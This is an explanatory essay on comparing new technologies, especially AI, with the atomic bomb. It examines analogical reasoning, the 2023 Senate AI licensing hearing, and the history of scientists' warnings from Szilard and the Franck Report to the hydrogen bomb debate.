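# Comparing New Technologies with the Atomic Bomb, from Early Computers to AI

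## What it means to compare a technology with the atomic bomb

The nuclear analogy is an argument that another technology shares a feature with nuclear weapons or nuclear power, and that people should therefore judge or treat it similarly. Since 1945 scientists, politicians and journalists have applied it to computers, genetic engineering, nanotechnology (the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules), cyber weapons and artificial intelligence. They have variously argued that the new technology could kill as many people as the bomb, that its builders resemble the physicists of the 1940s, or that governments could regulate it much as they regulate uranium. A reader can accept any one of these arguments and reject the others.

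### The bomb and the reactor

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons in Berlin and found barium, an element little more than half as heavy as uranium, among the products. The uranium nucleus had broken in two. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the products weighed less than the original nucleus, and by Einstein's equation the missing mass must have turned into energy. Hahn's former colleague Lise Meitner, a refugee in Sweden, and her nephew Otto Frisch did the calculations. Frisch named the process "fission", a term from cell biology.

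Fission also releases neutrons, usually two or three, and each can split another nucleus, creating a chain reaction. If every fission sets off two more, the number doubles at each step and reaches about 1.2 million billion billion after eighty steps, the number of atoms in roughly half a kilogram of uranium. All eighty steps take about a millionth of a second, and a bomb has to hold its metal together for that long. In a power reactor, rods of neutron-absorbing material keep the average at one new fission for each old one. The rate of fission therefore stays constant, as the radiation safety officer Peter Caracappa explained in PBS's *What is the difference between the nuclear material in a bomb*.

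Natural uranium can't be used in a bomb because only about 0.7 per cent of it is uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, to roughly three to five per cent for commercial reactor fuel and over 90 per cent for weapons, according to the Department of Energy's *Beyond Oppenheimer* (2023). A bomb can also be made with plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor. Either way, a bomb-maker needs a scarce material that only large plants can produce. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* describes enrichment as the main barrier to a uranium bomb, and much of the later argument about other technologies is over whether they have a similar barrier.

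The atomic bomb was used less than seven years after the discovery of fission, and in that time some physicists warned one another and their governments of what was coming. The United States created the Manhattan Project, its bomb programme, in August 1942. On 2 December of that year, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first controlled, self-sustaining chain reaction. According to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, the United States tested a plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, then dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima on 6 August and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki on 9 August. In an article carried by the history site Bunk, the historian Alex Wellerstein found that estimates of the combined death toll in the two cities cluster around two figures, 110,000 and 210,000.

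### How an argument from analogy works

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case, the source, to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one, the target. The two are known to share some features, and the source has a further one, so the person making the argument concludes that the target probably or possibly has it too. Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from 1785. Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun as the Earth does, that several have moons, and that all turn on an axis. He concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that they too had inhabitants.

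Counting resemblances does not work as a way to judge an argument by analogy. Bartha repeats an absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour gather in groups, but nobody expects congruent line segments to do so, because those shared rules have nothing to do with why swans flock.

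In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns, one for features of the source and one for features of the target. Horizontal relations are the resemblances between the columns. Vertical relations connect features within a column, such as having a moon and supporting life, and Hesse required them to be causal. Reid could name many resemblances between the planets, but he could say very little about which of them life depended on.

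Bartha thinks Hesse's test is slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning too. The prediction was reasonable, although he had only a strong correlation and no causal theory linking the twelve properties to the thirteenth. Bartha's own test requires a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the inferred one. It also requires that there be no critical difference, which is a known difference that would break that connection in the target. Which differences are critical depends on the conclusion. For example, a bomb is a lump of rare metal and an AI model is a file, which matters enormously if the question is whether an inspector could find and count AI models, but hardly at all if it is whether AI could kill a great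 many people.

Psychologists have also studied how people understand comparisons. Dedre Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, distinguished attributes, which belong to one object, from relations, which hold between objects. Someone who says that a battery is like a reservoir means that both store energy and release it to power something, not that both tend to be cylindrical. When only attributes match, as when a sunflower looks like the sun, Gentner calls it a mere appearance match and says it explains little.

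A modern data centre and the wartime enrichment works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, are both enormous and guarded, and both use a lot of electricity. These are shared attributes, and they prove nothing about danger. An example of a relation is that nobody can make the dangerous product without such a plant. This was true of uranium, and if it were also true of AI, it would be useful to a regulator.

Shared relations are not enough either. Bartha disagrees here with Gentner, who held that people favour whole systems of connected relations over isolated ones. For example, one might argue that microbes may live on Mars because they live in frozen Antarctic lakes. Present-day Mars, which is frozen, matches Antarctica more fully than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, but the argument is stronger for ancient Mars because cold is an obstacle to life. Judging an analogy therefore requires knowing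 how each feature affects the conclusion, which structure alone cannot show.

There is another reason to be careful with a source as vivid as the bomb. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, reviews evidence that people tend to recall past cases that look like the present one on the surface, and often miss cases that share its structure. In one experiment, the psychologists Trench and Minervino asked people to make a persuasive case about a scenario that paralleled a film they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. 70 per cent used the film as their analogy when the scenario also looked like the film, compared with 30 per cent when it did not. The experiment was not about technology policy, but it suggests that how easily a comparison comes to mind is poor evidence that it fits.

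Analogies also differ in how much they have to prove. Bartha distinguishes arguments meant to make a conclusion probable from arguments meant only to show that it deserves investigation. "AI may be as dangerous as nuclear weapons, so somebody should look into it" needs far less support from the comparison than "AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons".

### Three claims in one comparison

The magnitude claim is that a technology could do harm on the scale of nuclear war. The project claim is that people are building it as they built the bomb, through scientists who bear a similar responsibility and are racing against rivals. The control claim is that the institutions governing nuclear technology, such as licensing bodies and international inspectors, can serve as a model for governing another technology.

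A technology can resemble the bomb in one of these ways without resembling it in the others. A virus engineered in a small laboratory might kill as many people as a nuclear war, without a giant programme or a material like uranium that could be measured. The American effort to land on the Moon had a race, a deadline and state money, as the Manhattan Project did, but it did not threaten mass death. The claims also need different evidence, because a great danger is a good reason to want strict control but is not evidence of whether that control would work.

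Karim Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, divides the comparison into a "defining moment", when humanity releases a great force, and practical lessons for governance. The first part covers both how powerful the technology is and how it came about, and he judges these differently. He grants that AI is as groundbreaking as fission, but argues that fission came out of a military programme in a world war, and AI out of non-governmental laboratories in relative peace. On governance, his answer is mixed. Nuclear inspectors work with fixed quantities, 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 of uranium-235, whereas any limit on compute, the processing power used to train AI models, would have to change as the algorithms improved. Without contradicting himself, Kamel accepts something like the magnitude claim, rejects much of the project claim and accepts part of the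 control claim.

### "A great analogy"

On 16 May 2023 a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee questioned three witnesses about regulating AI: Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Christina Montgomery of IBM; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a critic of current AI. The hearing's best-remembered nuclear comparison came near the end. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Judiciary Committee's printed record of the hearing, shows that the comparison grew out of two earlier remarks.

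Senator Josh Hawley opened by asking whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". His question raised the magnitude claim without asserting it. Senator Lindsey Graham later extended the comparison to nuclear power. He said the bomb had put a cloud over humanity but nuclear power might help with climate change, and that "you just can't go build a nuclear power plant" because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to license it. He asked whether AI tools should need a licence too, and Altman said yes.

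At the end of the questioning, Senator Peter Welch returned to this and said a regulatory agency would do much of what Graham had been talking about. He said that "you don't build a nuclear reactor without getting a license", and that you don't build an AI system without a licence and independent testing either. Altman answered, "I think it's a great analogy." Welch was proposing a licence for AI, since none existed, although his words sound like a description of an existing rule.

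Hesse's two columns make it easier to see what he was relying on.

| Power reactor (source) | AI system (target) |
|---|---|
| An accident can hurt people who had no part in running the plant | A failure or misuse can hurt people who had no part in making the system |
| The public wants the product | The public wants the product |
| Engineers can describe the finished plant to a regulator before building it | Developers learn much of what a system can do after training it |
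| The builder needs a licence first | *Inferred:* the developer should need a licence first |

The first two rows carry over to AI reasonably well, but the third is harder to apply. A reactor's review comes before construction, and it is not clear which step in making an AI system corresponds to the start of construction. Welch spoke of *building* an AI system, but the tests Altman proposed were ones a model would have to pass before *deployment*, and Marcus wanted checks both before and after release. Altman also told the senators that OpenAI had spent well over six months examining GPT-4, then its newest model, after it had finished training.

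It was also unclear which systems would need the licence. Senator Mazie Hirono said she could not picture a scheme that covered so vast a tool. Altman replied that he meant later systems, closer to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), not the models of the day. Montgomery opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI. The argument still does fairly well by the weaker of Bartha's two standards, because reactor licensing gives a sound reason to look into licensing AI, but "great" overstates its strength.

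The source of the comparison is a nuclear reactor, which has little in common with a bomb beyond the physics. A bomb releases its energy in an instant, and a reactor is designed to prevent that. The difference changes what one can infer from the comparison. Companies do not apply for permits to make atomic bombs for sale, and in the United States the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the Manhattan Project's assets to a government commission. Reasoning from the bomb therefore leads towards state ownership or a ban. A power plant is a legitimate business that operates under conditions, so a company that sells AI can welcome that comparison and stay in business. Marcus had warned minutes earlier of regulatory capture, in which rules that only large firms can afford to follow keep small ones out. Altman had himself mentioned the burden on small companies.

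It also means that Hawley's fear and Welch's proposal could each be right without the other. Someone can support licensing while thinking AI no more dangerous than a power station, and anyone who really believes the magnitude claim ought to find a licence a rather mild response.

The proposal hardly needed the nuclear example. In the same hearing, Marcus preferred the Food and Drug Administration, which makes a company show that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it. Senator Cory Booker talked about cars, and Graham about ladders. Several examples that support the same conclusion do strengthen it, though each has its own record of successes and failures. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures, and his examples included the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked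 body that inspects nuclear sites.

Altman had already cited the IAEA that morning as a precedent for international rules on AI. That is also a claim about control, but it draws on a different part of the nuclear field. Power plants and bombs share a supply chain, and a country that can enrich uranium for reactors is often only months from weapons-grade material, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Do Countries Create Nuclear Weapons*. Nuclear power therefore has two layers of supervision. National licensing is meant to prevent accidents, and international inspection is meant to catch governments that divert their fuel. Welch's comparison covers only licensing. Graham, who had done most to bring the power plant into the discussion, saw this gap and told Altman that unless a world body did something about China, "you'll never quite get this right".

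## What scientists warned of before Hiroshima

Scientists were talking about atomic weapons four decades before anyone knew how to make them. In the early 1900s the chemist Frederick Soddy and the physicist Ernest Rutherford found that a radioactive atom releases energy as it turns into another element, and that the energy is enormous for so little matter. In 1904 Soddy told an audience of British military engineers that whoever learned to control its release would have a weapon that could destroy the earth. He did not expect this to happen. He reasoned that because the earth still existed, the energy had stayed locked up so far and would probably remain so.

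H. G. Wells took the science from Soddy's popular book on radium but left out Soddy's reassurance. In his novel *The World Set Free* (1914), aircraft drop "atomic bombs" that keep exploding for days. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that Wells also imagined the political consequences, with the weapons favouring the attacker so heavily that nations have to form a world government to control them. The novel changed no government's policy, but the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932.

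### The chain reaction and the secret patent

In a lecture in September 1933, Rutherford said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". He meant the method then in use, firing particles at atoms, and he was right about it because it used far more energy than it released. Szilard, who had left Nazi Germany for London, read about the lecture in a newspaper. By his own account, he was waiting at a traffic light on Southampton Row when he thought of a way around the problem. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction and perhaps make a bomb.

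Szilard did not know of any such element, and his experiments did not find one. The discovery of fission was still five years away. Ord concludes that a flat dismissal by a leading expert is weaker evidence than it sounds, and people now often apply this lesson to AI. The point is fair, but Rutherford's remark is famous because it turned out wrong, and people rarely record the dismissals that proved correct.

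In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and in 1936 he assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He later wrote that, because he had read Wells, he "did not want this patent to become public". Katja Grace, who studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of AI, was less sure of his motive. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her findings, he may instead have wanted to bring the idea to the military's attention. Britain's later interest in the bomb did not come from the patent, which Grace and Ord agree achieved very little.

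### Keeping fission quiet

News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939, and he realised that uranium might be the element he had been looking for. He planned to ask Enrico Fermi, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, to keep quiet about the possibility of a chain reaction, but a bad cold delayed him. Within about a week, Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer had each thought of the possibility independently.

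Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be conservative, but Ord shows that they meant opposite things by it. Fermi thought a careful scientist should play down an unproven possibility, while Szilard thought a careful person should assume the chain reaction would work and take precautions. When they met with the Hungarian physicist Edward Teller in March 1939, Szilard and Teller opposed publication. Fermi favoured it but accepted the majority's decision.

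Joliot-Curie's group, however, published in *Nature* on 18 March and again on 22 April. The second paper reported a measurement showing that fission released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. According to Ord, the French scientists wanted credit for their hard-won discoveries. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr also opposed secrecy on principle, believing that science had to be open and stand above national disputes. On 29 April German officials held a secret meeting on fission, and the war office started a secret project immediately afterwards. MIRI blames the French publication for starting several countries' weapons programmes. That may be too strong. Three physicists had quickly reached the same idea, so somebody else might well have published within months if Joliot-Curie had kept silent.

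Szilard had more success the next year. He persuaded Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that graphite could slow neutrons well enough for a reactor. German physicists measured graphite badly and ruled it out. They used heavy water instead, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged their only supply. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner sent Szilard a draft article on what would later be called plutonium, and agreed to delay publishing it.

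Grace concludes that Szilard's efforts probably slowed the German project, though this may not have mattered much because the project fell far behind for other reasons. Ord is usually taken to be the more sceptical of the two, as in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works. Ord's main evidence is Soviet spying, which produced some 10,000 typed pages by one Soviet estimate. He reckons key ideas leaked from the American and British programmes within two months to two years.

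Grace and Ord disagree less than they seem to, because they focus on different cases. Grace was judging what scientists kept from Germany, mostly before the large wartime programme existed. Ord's pessimism comes mainly from what Soviet agents later took from guarded laboratories. He too thinks that silence about graphite probably hurt the Germans, but he sees some reason for doubt, because Soviet scientists published accurate graphite figures in a prominent journal and the Germans apparently never noticed. Silence could also reveal that secret work was under way. In 1940 Soviet physicists guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb because well-known names had stopped appearing in the journals.

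### The letter to Roosevelt

While he was asking physicists to say less in public, Szilard drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt and persuaded Albert Einstein to sign it. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* recounts that the letter, dated 2 August 1939, warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. The evidence about Germany was circumstantial. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized, and the physicist Carl von Weizsäcker, who would understand what uranium could do, had close ties to the German government. According to *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007), the Einstein letters emphasised those ties. Szilard's guess was nevertheless correct, since the German project had begun that spring.

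The letter's connection to the Manhattan Project is weaker than Physics World suggests when it credits the letter with eventually leading to the project. Roosevelt set up an advisory committee on uranium, but MIRI finds no sign that it caused the later acceleration. Ord describes the committee as badly run and short of money. He puts American spending at about $15 million in the three years before the government made a major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after.

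The stronger push came from Britain. In 1939 a French physicist had estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium-235, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect neutrons back in. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in England, calculated that a bomb using fast neutrons would need only "a pound or two". They wrote secretly to the British government, warning that no shelter could protect people from a German bomb and that the most effective reply would be the threat of a similar one. Britain's MAUD committee then studied the idea and sent its report to Washington in 1941. The head of the American committee filed the report away and did not show it to his scientists until the physicist Mark Oliphant flew over from Britain to ask why nobody had answered.

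These figures were far too encouraging. The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of enriched uranium, although it would have worked with less. The MAUD report put the cost of a uranium-235 plant at $20 million, but the American plants cost more than forty times as much. Frisch and Peierls were still right in their main conclusion that a bomb small enough to use in the war was possible.

Germany never came close to completing the bomb that scientists had feared. Einstein said in 1947 that if he had known this, "I would have done nothing". Ord nevertheless thinks the fear was reasonable. Germany had an early start and spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States did on the Manhattan Project. In April 1942 its physicists achieved a net gain of neutrons in an experimental reactor, three months before the Americans did. But half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the scientific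 literature before 1933 had emigrated, and the government never gave the rest the resources to go much further. Racing to build a bomb was also partly counterproductive, because signs of American work slightly sped up the German effort.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942 Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley, California. There Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion, which would be hotter than anything before it on earth, could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse together. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, powers the sun. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

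Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, looked at the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he told John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer, meanwhile, had taken a train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the two men decided they needed experiments to settle the matter. At Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, Teller set the physicist Emil Konopinski to work on a fuller calculation. The surviving report, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, a year after the first test.

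Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which radiation removes it. At such temperatures the electrons have come loose from the nuclei, and they take energy from the nuclei and give it off as X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it. They called the ratio of losses to gains the "safety factor". As long as it stays above 1, the reaction dies out.

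They deliberately exaggerated the gains by assuming that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the most energetic likely reaction, and that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion. The safety factor still stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered, but it shrank as the air got hotter, which they found "disquieting". Wiescher's *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* quotes a passage in which they put the factor at about 1.6 just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV.

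That margin is wider than it sounds, because 10 MeV corresponds to more than 100 billion degrees. In a public explanation that March, Bethe (1946) estimated that the air or water around a bomb would reach about one million degrees. To ignite the atmosphere, a bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air at once, because the fragments from fusion would otherwise fly out of the hot region before giving up their energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller calculated that this would take a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres. In the 1950s physicists at Oak Ridge measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei directly and found it less likely than the report had assumed. For security reasons, nobody had told them plainly why the measurements mattered.

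The best-known part of the story comes from the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote in a Sunday newspaper supplement in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. When the radiation physicist Horace Dudley repeated this in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* (2023), the science writer Philip Ball wonders how much of Buck's interview with Compton took place, since many of Compton's quotations match his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

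The surviving calculation doesn't provide a probability either, because its safety factor of 1.6 is a ratio of energies and can't be converted into odds. The popular version, in which the physicists detonated the bomb without knowing whether the world would end, is therefore wrong. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 forum post, corrects an AI researcher who had used that version in a warning about AI.

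The calculation itself could still have been mistaken. Ord points out that wartime secrecy ruled out any outside review and that the scientists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. He compares the calculation with the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Los Alamos predicted a yield of 5 megatons, equivalent to 5 million tons of TNT. The actual yield was three times that because its scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller themselves allowed for the "distant possibility" of some other kind of burning that they had not considered.

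But Bethe had an independent check. The elements in air and water are also common in stars, where temperatures reach 20 million degrees. If their nuclei reacted readily at such temperatures, the stars would already have used them up. This makes an overlooked reaction much less plausible, though Bethe called it only supporting evidence because astronomers also relied on theory for the temperatures inside stars.

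### Bohr's appeal

By 1944 some of the scientists worried less about Germany than about what would follow the war. Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark, expected a dangerous arms race if the Soviet Union learned of the bomb only when its allies used it. He proposed telling the Soviet government beforehand and making it a partner in a new system of control.

According to Ord, Roosevelt liked the idea and sent Bohr to persuade Winston Churchill, who rejected it without considering it. But that September Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing to keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union, and to have Bohr's activities investigated in case he leaked information.

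Ord argues that Bohr's plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies already had much of the information. Churchill and Roosevelt did not know that. Nobody can say whether the plan would have prevented the Cold War. Soon after it failed, the American government made similar proposals for international control.

### The Franck Report

On 2 June 1945 Compton briefed his Chicago staff on the work of the Interim Committee, which was advising the new president, Harry Truman, about the bomb. Nine days later a group of seven scientists at the laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck and including Szilard, finished a report for the Secretary of War. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) started from the premise that science could not offer an adequate defence against atomic weapons, then considered whether the United States could keep itself safe by acting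 alone.

The scientists argued that secrecy would fail within a few years because foreign scientists already knew the basic facts. Buying up the world's uranium would not work either, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the earth's land and almost certainly had its own. American industry could build more and better bombs than anyone else, but a larger stockpile would not stop a surprise attack. An enemy might hide bombs in every major city and set them off together. The only remaining options were an international agreement and the dispersal of American cities and factories, so that no area of 500 square miles would be worth attacking.

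An agreement to ban the bomb would require trust. Franck and colleagues thought that a country which secretly built such a weapon and suddenly dropped it on a city would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted a ban. They proposed first showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If Japan then refused an ultimatum, the United States might still use the bomb with international and public approval.

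The scientists had a separate argument for readers who thought international control was hopeless. If an arms race was inevitable, they argued, the United States should delay it as long as possible to extend its lead, which meant not even demonstrating the bomb. They thought a surprise attack on Japan would be a mistake whether or not international control was achievable.

This second argument was weaker. It assumed that without a demonstration other countries would join the race reluctantly and rely on guesswork, but Soviet agents had already sent home a summary of the MAUD report in 1941. Still, the Soviet government expanded its programme immediately after Hiroshima proved that the bomb worked, so there was something to gain from delay.

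The Franck Report forecast that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviet Union to need up to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Ord cites estimates that spying saved it one to two years. Without spies it might have taken five or six years, a little longer than the report predicted but far less than Groves expected. The report was also right about uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, but this did not prevent the Soviet bomb.

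The Franck Report underestimated how powerful the weapons would become. It predicted a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in ten years. The first test, five weeks later, was about that size, and Castle Bravo was about 750 times more powerful within nine years. Elsewhere the report overstated the bomb's power, calling it a million times more destructive than a German rocket bomb. A military censor changed "million" to "thousand", which was closer, since a V-2 carried about a ton of explosive and the Hiroshima bomb had the force of about 13,000 tons.

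Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Interim Committee's scientific panel, made up of Compton, Fermi, Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, had looked for a harmless demonstration that would persuade Japan to surrender, and reluctantly concluded that there was none. Its reply of 16 June, reproduced in Famous Trials' *Scientific Panel's Recommendation on the Immediate Use of Nuclear weapons* (1945), mentions an obligation to help save American lives. The panel did advise telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the weapon before it was used. On 21 June the committee confirmed its decision to use the bomb.

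Some scientists also doubted that holding back would promote peace. Teller suggested in early July that using the bomb in war might show people how terrible it was and make them more determined to prevent another such war. Ord thinks both this effect and the bad precedent feared by Franck's group were probably real, but does not know which was stronger.

### The Szilard petition

Szilard had already tried to reach Truman through James Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. According to Szilard, Byrnes replied that the country had spent two billion dollars on the bomb and Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Szilard and 69 others in the Manhattan Project then signed a petition to the president on 17 July 1945, the day after the first test.

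The scientists who signed Szilard's petition asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan knew the full terms of surrender and still refused, and to consider the danger of starting an arms race before making his decision. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. Groves held it until 1 August, when he passed it to the office of the Secretary of War, and Truman never saw it. On 26 July the Allies had called on Japan to surrender unconditionally, without mentioning a new kind of weapon. Ord judges that the petition's main effect was to encourage Groves to act against Szilard and dismiss many of the signers.

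## What scientists warned of after Hiroshima, and what happened

After Hiroshima made the bomb public, scientists whose secret petitions had failed could speak openly. In the autumn of 1945 they formed associations at Chicago, Oak Ridge, Los Alamos and New York, which soon joined to form the Federation of American Scientists. That December a group in Chicago founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Its editor, the biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch, had helped write the Franck Report.

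The scientists first fought the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the army a large say in atomic research. Time reported that they disliked its emphasis on secrecy and thought it treated the atom mainly as a weapon. Congress dropped the bill and in 1946 set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission instead. This was a victory for the scientists, though the new law was also strict about secrecy.

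### Scaring people into reason

The scientists' larger aim was international control of atomic energy, and they tried to win support for it by frightening people. In January 1946 the magazine *Collier's* published "I'm a Frightened Man" by Harold Urey, the chemist who had discovered heavy hydrogen. Spencer-Bragg's *Are Scientists Inhuman?* quotes its best-known line, "All the scientists I know are frightened men". In March the Federation published *One World or None*, a cheap paperback that sold about 100,000 copies. Its contributors included Einstein, Bohr, Oppenheimer and Szilard. The physicist Philip Morrison, who had inspected the ruins of Hiroshima, described what one such bomb would do to New York.

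Time's *World War III Preview*, a review of the book, describes warnings about politics as well as physics. Urey predicted that Americans would lose their liberties to a military dictatorship, with secret police hunting for spies, long before any bombs fell. Other countries would go the same way, and the result would be "deadly fear everywhere". The scientists' remedy was a world government strong enough to make war impossible.

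Rabinowitch later called the *Bulletin* part of a conspiracy to save civilisation by "scaring men into rationality". He and his colleagues thought that Americans saw the bomb as a lasting national advantage, and that only fear would make them give it up. Their warnings about the weapon mostly repeated the Franck Report's points about defence and secrecy, which were sound. Their argument for the remedy was weaker, since a frightened public might just as easily want more bombs.

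Some people at the time objected to "sensational" talk about the atom. *Infant atomic age at crossroads*, a 1946 newspaper article, notes their complaint and replies that the subject "pretty much defies hyperbole". Spencer-Bragg describes a different grievance, that scientists and politicians had worked together in secret, brought the world to the edge of destruction, and then told the public that it was responsible for preventing war.

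Urey's case shows that fear of the bomb could lead to arguments for war and for more powerful weapons. *An Open Letter to Dr. Harold C. Urey* (1946) attacked him for writing that the United States might have to fight a war of world conquest to keep other nations from using atomic weapons. In *Co-operation or Chaos?*, published that March, a writer who had worked on the bomb insisted that the scientists had not worked for four years to give their country "a great club". By 1950 Urey was publicly, though unhappily, arguing that the United States should build the hydrogen bomb.

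The historian Paul Boyer concluded in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985) that the campaign had backfired. It had taught Americans to fear atomic attack, and after hopes of international control collapsed, that fear made them more willing to support nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism. Opinion polls fit this account. In 1946, a little over half of Americans told Gallup they wanted the United Nations to become a world government that controlled all armed forces. By early 1950, a large majority wanted the United States to build the hydrogen bomb.

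Spencer Weart's *Nuclear Fear* (1988) gives another reason for doubting that scientists could steer the public in this way. Weart traced images of mad scientists, death rays and burnt-out worlds to well before the discovery of fission. Warnings about the bomb evoked these images, which were not tied to any particular policy. Some people demanded stronger defences, and many stopped thinking about the subject.

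Neither historian could observe what Americans would have wanted without the campaign. Between the two polls, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control, blockaded Berlin and tested its own bomb, and any of these could have hardened opinion. It is safer to conclude that fear failed to maintain public support for international control than that it created the arsenal. When Truman announced the Soviet test in September 1949, Time quoted Urey's response on behalf of the scientists: "We were never so sorry in our lives that we were so right."

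### The hydrogen bomb report

The Soviet test led the Atomic Energy Commission to ask its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, whether the United States should make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The proposed weapon, called the "Super", would use a fission bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. According to the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, the commissioners expected the weapon to obliterate 100 square miles or more.

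The General Advisory Committee's report (1949) explained why the Super differed from a larger fission bomb. Deuterium was cheap, and a designer who could ignite it could make the explosion larger by adding more. The only limit was the size of bomb that could be delivered, and a ship could carry a far larger one than an aircraft could. Only a full test could show whether a design worked, but the committee gave a determined effort "a better than even chance" of success within five years.

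All eight members at the meeting opposed that effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide" and that nobody should ever produce it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but wanted the American commitment to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed that the nations of the world jointly pledge not to develop such a weapon. They argued that other countries would probably detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

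The majority also argued on military grounds that an American hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one. If the Soviet Union ever used one, they thought, the United States could do comparable damage with its large stock of atomic bombs. They added that it was "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would succeed within a decade.

Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952, well within the five years, using a better method that Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found in 1951. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953 and a full two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The committee had judged American prospects correctly but had worried far too little about how soon the Soviet Union might succeed.

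Its advice may still have been sound. The physicist Herbert York, who had run the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, thought so, and argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the United States could safely have waited. In his view, the 500-kiloton fission bomb it had by late 1952 was powerful enough to destroy any city, and it could still have built a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union did so first. But Soviet physicists had begun work on a hydrogen bomb in 1948, before Truman's decision. Andrei Sakharov, one of its main designers, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for weakness. If both men were right, waiting would have done the United States little harm but would not have prevented the weapon.

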